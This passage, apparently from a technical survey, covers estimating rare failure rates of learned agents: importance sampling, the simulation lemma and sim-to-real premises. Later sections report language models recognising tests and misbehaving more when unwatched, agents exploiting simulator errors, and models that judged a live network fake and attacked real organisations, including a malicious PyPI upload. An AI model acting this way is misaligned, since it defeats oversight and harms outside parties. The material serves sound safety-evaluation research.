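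The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler search, which only retried the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent. The agent had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others. If a finished agent develops a new weakness, the predictor may miss it too. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain tests alongside the predictor and using the estimate from the plain tests if they find at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

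### Accelerated driving tests

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a related method for testing self-driving cars in *Nature*. They trained the vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, then used importance sampling to convert the results into estimates for ordinary traffic.

Training those vehicles is difficult because almost every moment of normal driving is uneventful, so the few dangerous moments have little influence on what the network learns. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the team therefore discarded long stretches where other road users behave as expected and kept moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. Michigan Engineering (2023) reports that tests on tracks imitating city and motorway driving showed a speed-up of thousands of times.

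A speed-up of 1,000 would cut a test from 100 million plain runs to 100,000 accelerated ones. The faster test could still give the wrong crash rate, so its result has to be checked against an independent estimate. A test track can't measure a crash rate this low, so that estimate has to come from a very large number of plain runs in a simulator with the same traffic.

In 2026, Feng and colleagues extended the method from testing to training. They used crashes and near misses that the car could have avoided to train a second driving policy, which takes over when the predicted risk is high.

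### A walking robot with a failure rate of 0.00036

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to robots. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, had to cross uneven ground without falling, getting stuck or hitting its body on an obstacle. At each step, the simulator could choose from 10,000 bumps and hollows that differed in position, width and height.

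A small network predicted a danger score for each choice. If the highest score was above 0.3, the simulator usually chose in proportion to the scores, with a 1% chance of choosing at random from the whole list. If no score was above 0.3, it always chose at random. Each run's weight was the product of the probability ratios from its steps.

From about 120,000 weighted runs, He and colleagues estimated that the original policy failed in 0.0358% of runs. After six rounds of training on dangerous terrain, a system that switched between the original policy and the retrained one failed in 0.0147%. The proposal made failures more frequent. At least 681 of the original policy's test runs failed, about 16 times as many as the estimated rate would produce in ordinary runs.

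He and colleagues report no plain-sampling check of their 0.0358% estimate, so the true rate is unknown. Such a check was feasible, because a relative standard error of 10% at this rate takes about 280,000 plain runs, little more than twice the number of weighted runs they used.

The check would be valuable because the same network selected the training terrain, the policy controlling the robot and the test terrain. If it wrongly rated one kind of bump as safe, the robot would get little practice on it, the safer policy might not take over, and the test would seldom include it. In a step where the network guided the choice, that bump could be up to 100 times rarer than in the original distribution. The published intervals can't reflect such a gap, because they come from resampling the runs that took place.

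The same study also shows how uneven weights reduce the information in a test. When He and colleagues used 50 weighted trials to evaluate a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, the effective sample size was only 12.4. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%, but the true rate is again unknown.

### Guaranteed limits from weighted runs

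The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't apply to importance sampling, because the result of a weighted run is no longer just 0 or 1. Dietrich and colleagues derived a valid upper limit for this case. They draw a fraction α of the runs from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then be larger than W = 1/(1 − α). With n runs and confidence 1 − δ, the limit is

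p ≤ Z̄ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted result and V is its sample variance. A good proposal reduces V and so tightens the limit. A proposal that looks in the wrong place gives a looser limit, but the guarantee still holds.

They used it to check regions of starting states that a simplified model had marked as safe. In the first example, a car follows another and has to brake in time. The car braked at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model but could reach only 3 in the simulator. In the second, a small quadcopter had to stay between two heights. Both systems had conventional controllers instead of learned policies, but the method treats the simulator as a black box, so it would work the same way with a neural network.

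Dietrich and colleagues measured the true failure probabilities with 100 million plain runs each and found 0.845% for the car and 1.37% for the aircraft. For the aircraft, a million weighted runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% at 99.9999% confidence, while a million plain runs gave 1.43%. The weighted runs' limit was correct and tighter, but plain sampling can measure failures this common without difficulty.

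The formula also shows why the method would not help with much rarer failures. Its last term remains even if no run fails, and with the aircraft's setting of α = 0.15 and 95% confidence, that term is about 10/n. A limit of one in a million therefore needs about ten million runs, while plain sampling needs only three million failure-free runs.

### One in a billion in a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. It can therefore do something harmful by chance even if the same prompt has produced harmless answers millions of times. Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of such events for a fixed prompt.

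Their proposal is an altered copy of the model. They add a small set of trainable parameters to the network and adjust them to increase

S − λ × D,

where S is a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, and D measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's. The factor λ changes during training. If the importance weights become too uneven, it grows and holds the copy closer to the original. After training, the copy produces a fresh set of texts, and the program weights each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models.

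Most of the 319 test events were harmless, such as the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation of "Once upon a time", which made it possible to check the answers. The reference calculation adds up the probabilities that the original model gives the token at each step until the token appears, rather than counting how often it appears. Every text then contributes to the estimate, even if it never contains the token. For the rarest reported single-token events, the standard errors were about 1%, so Yang and colleagues could test their method against well-measured probabilities as low as one in a billion.

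The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. Estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the reference in 95% of repetitions. The last column compares total computation, including training the altered copy.

| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Weighted runs | Gain in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
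| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| The same three in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order, within 10 tokens | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007× |

The first row is an average over ten events. For common events, as in the last row, training the copy takes far more compute than plain sampling. Three tokens in any order are harder than three in a fixed order because the copy has to cover every order. The method also saved a lot of compute on Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, though generally less than on GPT-2.

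An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten may be enough to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar models. With only 128 weighted runs per estimate, roughly one in 20 estimates was off by more than a factor of about 15 for events rarer than one in ten million.

Underestimates were the main danger here too. When λ was too small, the copy concentrated on a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimates were much too low. The usual error measure, the average of (p̂/p − 1)², can hide this because an estimate of zero counts as an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high counts as 81. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this measure showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in factors of ten and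 treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

Applying the method to harmful actions would require a suitable score S. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command alone, since the harm can't happen without it. Some runs would be harmless because the agent lacked permission, but that only wastes samples. A score that favoured one way of deleting data and ignored the others would be worse, because the estimate could then miss most of the risk. Checking the answer would also have no shortcut like the token calculation, so an independent check at one in a billion would again take about 100 billion plain runs.

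## What must hold for a simulated probability to apply in the real world

Every probability so far describes a policy in a simulator or a model. People who ask for such a number usually want to know how often the agent will do harm in use, which takes a further inference: the violation probability is p in the simulator, so it is about p in use. The inference needs six premises:

1. Each scenario comes up as often in use as in the simulated runs.
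2. The physics and the other actors respond as they do in the simulator.
3. The agent receives similar observations.
4. The recorded event covers the harm that people care about.
5. The agent behaves the same way in both settings.
6. None of this changes after the test.

Formal work tends to cover only part of this list. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) lets the simulator and the real system differ in their starting states and transition probabilities, but assumes that they share states, actions and costs. A confidence interval covers none of the six, because it describes only the random variation between simulated runs.

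### How often each scenario comes up

If scenarios occur at different frequencies in the simulator than in the real world, an analyst can often correct the result by reweighting the existing runs. The braking car crashes with probability 0.04 from "far" and 0.2 from "near", so a test that starts half its runs in each state gives 0.12. If records show that real cars start in "near" only 10% of the time, the corrected figure is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.056. This works only if the real frequencies have been measured and the simulator has covered every real scenario, because a scenario with no runs has no estimated crash probability to reweight.

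Automated driving is a good test of this premise because records exist from both simulations and real roads. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the area around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

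All of these scenarios came from crashes that human drivers had. The study therefore measured how well the car avoids those crashes, but it could not count crashes that only a driverless car would have. The car has to be driven in ordinary traffic to find out whether it avoids more crashes than it adds.

The road record has been favourable overall. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities, and found about 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. This agrees with the direction of the simulated result, but it can't confirm the figures for fatal crashes, which are far rarer. By the same reasoning as the 3/p* rule for failure-free runs, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95%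 confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers.

Cars can also perform well on average and still handle a particular scenario badly. In autumn 2025, the school district of Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus, some of them after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo issued a recall that December. Stopped school buses appear in a tiny share of miles, so a test that samples miles at random would include few of them, but a large fleet encounters them every school day.

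In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison assumes that the human driver starts in the same situation as the car, including at the same speed. A driver who had already slowed down because of the school might have hit the child at a lower speed or not at all, so the result depends on the choice of scenario as well as on the model of human reactions.

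These records are stronger evidence about simulation than about reinforcement learning. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu et al., 2022) describes how researchers at Waymo trained driving policies by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers. The cars on the road also depend on software for perception, prediction and planning, and the crash statistics do not separate each part's contribution.

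### Physics and the simulation lemma

Suppose the real brakes fail in 30% of attempts instead of the simulated 20%. A car that crashes only if two braking attempts both fail then has a crash probability of 0.3² = 0.09, more than double the simulated 0.2² = 0.04, because the error affects both attempts. Errors can accumulate further over longer runs. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma, which limits how far these errors can shift the outcome. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the tightest version of the lemma possible under its assumptions.

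The proof follows the same policy in the simulator and in the real system. In each state, the probabilities of the possible next states differ between the two. Their overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and the mismatch δ is one minus the overlap. For the brakes, the overlap is min(0.8, 0.7) + min(0.2, 0.3) = 0.9, so δ is 0.1. δ is also the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states.

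If the mismatch is at most δ in every state, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap so far. After H steps, at least (1 − δ)^H is left. To apply this to the violation probability, we treat the unsafe state as one that a run never leaves, so that p is the probability of being there after H steps. With the same starting distribution in both systems,

|p_real − p_sim| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^H.

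For small errors, the right-hand side is close to H × δ. A mismatch of 0.001 per step over 100 steps gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. If the simulated risk is 0.001, the real risk could be anything from zero to about 0.096, which is nearly 100 times the simulated risk. To keep the shift below 0.0001, the mismatch would have to be about one in a million per step.

The original lemma has the same form for total reward, but it is looser because it can overcount misplaced probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 100. If the mismatch is 0.01, the original bound allows an error of up to 99, while Lobel and Parr's bound allows up to about 50.

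Even a simple system can reach the worst-case bound. Lobel and Parr reach it with two states, which here could be a robot that never fails in the simulator but fails with probability δ at every step in reality. Any steady hazard that the simulator leaves out has this form. Other errors can do less harm than the bound allows. For the braking car, the bound is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, but the actual shift is only 0.05.

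The bound is more useful if the analyst knows where the simulator's errors are. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that averages the mismatch over the states the policy visits in the simulator. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the error by time step. Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.1 on icy cells and exact everywhere else, and the policy spends one step on ice in one run out of 1,000. The simulated and real probabilities then differ by at most 0.0001. Applying the worst mismatch to all 100 steps of a run would give a bound of almost 1.

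In either form, someone has to measure δ on the real system. To show with 95% confidence that unmodelled events occur in fewer than one step in a million, engineers need about three million real steps without such an event. That is 30,000 runs of 100 steps, the same number needed to show directly that such events affect fewer than one run in 10,000. The lemma saves real testing when engineers can reuse the measurements for later policies. They can reuse test-bench data on the brakes for every later policy, but crash-free runs are evidence only about the policy that drove them.

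Legged robots show how much the details of simulated physics can matter. In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues at Google trained walking policies in simulation for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They identified inaccurate motor models and the delay between sensing and acting as two main causes of the sim-to-real gap. After they modeled both more accurately in the simulator, the policies transferred to the real robot.

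Other people are harder to model than motors because they react to the agent. If the surrounding traffic only replays a recording, a simulated car can cut into a gap without anyone braking or sounding a horn. More responsive simulated drivers reduce the problem, but they are fitted to recorded reactions. A policy that drives more aggressively than the recorded cars may provoke reactions that are not in the data, so δ can grow when the policy changes even though the simulator stays the same.

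### What the agent observes

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her movement history at each change, so it did not predict her path correctly. The car did not use a reinforcement learning agent, but many simulators would not reveal the same fault in one, because they give the policy a correct list of nearby road users and so the misclassification cannot happen.

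Engineers can simulate the raw camera and radar signals instead, or add errors to the list. These errors must match real sensor errors in pattern as well as frequency. Suppose the braking car's sensor misses the wall in 5% of steps, and the car coasts when this happens. If the misses are independent, each step fails to stop the car with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the crash probability is 0.24² ≈ 0.058. If low sun instead hides the wall for the whole approach in 5% of runs, the sensor misses the wall equally often, but the crash probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088.

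### Harm that the test does not record

A simulated crash probability can be correct and still leave out much of the harm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that handle objects over many steps, counts physical damage as only one of four parts of safety. The others are doing the steps of a task in a safe order, recognising when it is no longer safe to continue alone, and understanding instructions and surroundings correctly. The survey also notes that a small early error can stay hidden until the robot touches something much later, so each step may look competent while the risk builds up.

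In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A simulator that ends each run at the first collision would count this as one crash and would not simulate the attempt to pull over.

A broader definition of the unsafe event helps, but it also includes minor events, so the single probability becomes harder to interpret. The broader definition still misses any harm that happens after the run ends.

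### Agents that exploit the simulator

Training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward in the simulator, which can include exploiting the simulator's errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes simulated creatures that evolved to move fast by vibrating. Parts of their bodies sank into the ground between two updates of the physics engine, which then pushed them out and wrongly added energy. Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive to exploit errors. Luo and colleagues describe policies that fit the quirks of their training environment so closely that they fail after minor changes to it.

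David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs, then optimised a policy inside the imitation and tested it in the actual game. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controls how random the imitation is:

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the game |
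|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost every step of the imitation, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random moves, which scored 210. It had learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. Higher temperatures made the imitation more random, so these tricks became unreliable and the policy had to learn to dodge. Domain randomisation makes exploitation harder for a similar reason. However, Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find the best temperature, because the worst of the three policies scored highest in the imitation.

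More simulated runs do not help here, because the policy uses the same error in every one of them.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents built on language models can violate the behaviour premise in another way, because the text of a test often looks artificial. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They used 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions per record, such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance, and used the share of "test" answers as a score.

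They report the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

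Li and colleagues treat these values as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, since the questions suggest that it might be in a test. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real-use records came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic. Their scores also depend on writing style. Differences between the models that wrote the records accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally they would account for none.

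An agent's ability to recognise tests distorts the estimate only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of the runs it judges to be real use and 0.1% of the runs it judges to be tests, and it judges correctly 80% of the time in both settings. The violation probability is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28% in testing and 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82% in real use, about three times as high.

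Experiments differ in how much the model's behaviour changes. One approach is to alter the model's internal activity so that it represents the situation less as a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that this later model showed modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

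*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that the internal direction representing "this is a test" overlaps with the one for refusing requests, so suppressing the first may weaken refusals directly. The model would then become less safe without any change in what it recognises. When the experimenters intervened on individual neurons to separate the two, refusals partly recovered while the model still seldom mentioned tests.

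Editing a model's written reasoning avoids that overlap, but the results also vary. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on open models' answers. The direction of the effect can depend on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits.

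Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it studied almost never mentioned a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six of its models differed between test prompts and real ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

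The best answer to this objection is a test that looks like real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell these scenarios from real deployment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests focusing on making the task plausible, since this affected whether models recognized a test more than the realism of the setting did. Such scenarios take a lot of work to build, and the next generation of models may recognize tests that today's models do not.

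### When the agent takes reality for a test

In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems while their written reasoning described a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In the tests, a model was asked to break into a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In six of the runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

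In the most elaborate attack, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the date shown was in 2026.

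Anthropic first attributed the models' behavior to a false belief. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, it judged that the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

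The incidents suggest that misbehaviour in an obvious simulation matters even when the model recognises the test and knows that nobody can get hurt. A model that acts recklessly whenever it concludes that a setting is fake will also do so in real settings that it mistakes for fake ones. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added a measure of dangerous actions that a model takes after concluding that a setting is fake. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model scores significantly better on this measure than Mythos 5.

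Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, but this is not the probability of a violation in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released versions. The incidents show that violations in a test can have consequences outside it when the agent can reach a network. Fortune (2026) reported a similar case from the same month, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

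### Changes after the test

Even a perfect simulator describes only the conditions its builders set it up for. Suppose the brakes fail in 20% of attempts for ten months of the year and in 50% during two months of winter, giving crash probabilities of 0.04 and 0.25. The average crash probability over the year is (10 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.25) / 12 = 0.075, but a simulator calibrated in July would give 0.04. Engineers could add winter to the scenario distribution, but they can add only the changes they foresee.

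A change can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars could cross such junctions but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that the outage had caused a surge of requests. Cars waiting for a reply blocked traffic, and the company paused its service. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would have missed this delay, because it came from many cars requesting confirmation at the same time.

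Retraining the agent also makes the old estimate out of date. Engineers can easily repeat the simulated test, but they need records from real use to check whether the simulator itself is out of date.

### What vehicle regulators require

Vehicle regulators accept simulated evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, include this condition. Guidelines from the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules take the same approach and list five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test.

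Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must document the simulator's assumptions and limits, check the software and its numerical errors, compare its output with physical tests, and estimate the uncertainty in the results. This evidence mostly concerns the physics and the sensors. The UN guidelines deal with the other premises by combining simulation with a catalogue of scenarios, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The monitoring can reveal missing scenarios and changed conditions.

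Comparing a simulator with physical tests supports its accuracy only in the conditions tested. A braking model that matches 50 stops on a dry track may be wrong on ice, and the dangerous manoeuvres that simulation is meant to replace have the fewest physical tests. A simulated probability that meets these requirements is therefore more credible, but it is still not a rate measured on the road.

### Uses that need weaker premises

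Many uses of a simulator do not require an exact probability. To compare two policies, engineers only need the order to be right. If the brakes fail with probability q, the car that brakes twice crashes with probability q² and the one that coasts first crashes with probability q. Since q² is smaller than q for every q between 0 and 1, braking twice is safer even if the simulated failure rate is badly wrong. Similarly, if the simulator estimates crash probabilities of 0.04 and 0.20 for two policies and neither estimate is off by more than 0.05, the real values are at most 0.09 and at least 0.15, so the order holds.

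Comparisons between policies fail when the simulator's errors favour one of them. In the Doom experiment, the policy with the best simulated score had the worst real score. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when it recreated the PyPI incident as a simulated test. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The gap suggests an improvement, but the size of that improvement in a real setting is uncertain.

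Finding a fault requires even weaker conditions. A single simulated crash is useful if the situation could occur in reality and the policy would respond to it in the same way, regardless of how probable either is. Engineers can replay the run to check both conditions, and they lose some time if the crash came from a simulator bug.

Rejecting a bad candidate is also easier than approving a good one. Suppose the simulation lemma limits the difference between the simulated and real failure rates to 10 percentage points, and the highest permitted failure rate is 1%. A policy that fails in 30% of simulated runs must fail in at least 20% of real ones, so the engineers can reject it without running it on a robot. A policy that fails in 0.1% of simulated runs may fail in between 0% and 10.1% of real ones, so the engineers can't use the same simulator to show that it is safe enough.

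## Testing and bounding the difference between simulator and reality

If the mismatch between simulator and reality is known, the simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation in reality. Engineers still have to measure the mismatch, train the policy to tolerate it, or find evidence that doesn't depend on it. Recent methods take each of these approaches, and they require anywhere from zero to thousands of real runs.

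### Verifying in simulation, then trying the hardware

The most direct approach is to test a policy thoroughly in simulation and then see whether it works on the machine. Curcio and colleagues built a training method around this approach for their pole-balancing cart and four-rotor drone. The method uses an evolution strategy, which makes small random changes to the network's weights, runs each altered copy and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. According to *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which reuses the method, one advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is that an evolution strategy scores whole runs, so it still works when a controller acts so often that successive states are almost identical.

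The method works as follows:

1. Use a simplified linear model of the machine to calculate a small region of starting states from which a conventional controller is safe.
2. Train the network on representative starts from that region.
3. Test it by SMC on fresh scenarios, with a permitted violation probability of 1% and 99% confidence.
4. If a run breaks a constraint or earns too little reward, add its scenario to the training set, retrain and start the test again from scratch.
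5. If no run fails, enlarge the region in one direction and return to step 2. If no policy passes on the larger region, go back to the last verified one and try another direction.

The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the original for the cart and 224 times for the drone. The drone's ratio is larger mostly because the drone has twelve variables and the cart has four. In both cases the region grew by an average of about 57% along each axis.

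Curcio and colleagues compared the results with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and three variants of it. One variant shapes the reward to favour stability, one adjusts a penalty for violations, and one learns a correction to the conventional controller. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs with a violation:

| Policy | Cart, original region | Cart, enlarged | Drone, original region | Drone, enlarged |
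|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC, stability reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC, adjusted penalty | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC, learned correction | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

The zeros mean that no test run failed, which supports a violation probability of at most 1%. They partly reflect the method, which keeps training until a policy passes. The SAC policies were trained for a fixed million steps, with no extra training on the scenarios they failed. Training the cart's network also used far more computing power, taking 2.5 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while SAC took about four hours on one.

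The hardware tests included only the evolution-strategy networks and the conventional controller, not the SAC policies, so they can't show whether a policy with 13.66% violations in simulation also fails more often on a real cart. On the cart, all three controllers kept the pole up from three starting distances, with and without a strong fan blowing. If each controller had one run for each of these six combinations, six runs without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 39%, at 95% confidence. On the drone, the conventional controller failed in the wind and both networks completed the course.

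Passing the simulated test did not guarantee success on the real machine. Curcio and colleagues also tried policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same 1% test on the small original region. The policy trained without simulated noise failed to stabilise the cart, while the one trained with noise succeeded, though less steadily than its final version. For the drone, both first-stage policies failed in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator.

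Curcio and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a large verified region to transfer to hardware, and suggest using the region's size to measure readiness. Their comparison is weak evidence for this because the later policies had also received more training.

The 99% confidence applies only to a single test. It rests on a theorem that Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, built into an earlier version of the loop. But the loop tests a new policy after every failure and every enlargement, and Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for repeated attempts. With 30 attempts, the chance of accepting at least one policy that exceeds the limit can reach 26%.

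The certificate is also easy to overstate. This kind of test can only show that falls are unlikely, but *SMC-ES* describes a simulated humanoid that never falls, whatever its initial state.

### Training against disagreement between simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, but those versions may all share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An agent chooses once between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there with probability 0.55 and the second with 0.50. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher. If the cost limit allows a probability of at most 0.55, training picks the first action because its expected reward is higher, but its real probability of 0.60 exceeds the limit. Averaging over the simulators doesn't help,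 because they all underestimate the probabilities.

SPiDR adds a safety margin during training. It starts from a relative of the simulation lemma:

real expected cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × D.

D is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, γ is the discount factor, and L describes how quickly the expected future cost changes between nearby states. If the simulated car stops after 10 metres and the real one after 10.3, the distance is 0.3 metres. This measure suits physical systems better than the overlap of probabilities used earlier, which would be zero for these two outcomes however close they were.

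The main safety theorem is that if training adds the worst possible gap at each step to the cost, any policy that stays within the limit in simulation also does so in reality. Nobody can calculate that gap without real data, so SPiDR replaces it with λv, where v is the variance between simulator predictions and λ is a fixed weight. The predictions come from several copies of the simulator with different friction, mass or motor strength, which each predict the next state at every step. If three copies predict speeds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second, the variance is about 0.027, and with λ = 45 the cost of the step rises by 1.2. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which the outcome depends strongly on the unknown parameters.

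A second theorem connects the substitute with the real gap:

gap ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as the number of copies grows.

Here ε limits how far the real system may be from the average of the simulators, and adding more simulators does not reduce it. The assumption behind ε excludes any real event that none of the simulators can produce. If no simulator contains a patch of oil, their predictions for that spot are identical, and v adds nothing to the cost. A large enough λ can compensate for small errors, but choosing it requires knowing ε, which depends on the real system.

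As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten trials per policy. The robot's cost counted the steps in which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs might hit each other. SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both machines, while ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. Widening the randomisation did not solve this in a simulated version of the race car, where policies trained with four times the original throttle range still broke the limit when the experimenters switched to a more realistic car.

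This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but ten trials provide little evidence about rare accidents, and the limit applies to the average cost rather than to each run. The method also used some real data. The recommended way to set λ is to start with a large value on the real system and lower it until the measured cost approaches the limit. According to As and colleagues, the first deployment is already safe and later ones only improve performance. That holds if the first λ is large enough, which engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator.

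### Measuring the gap and planning around it

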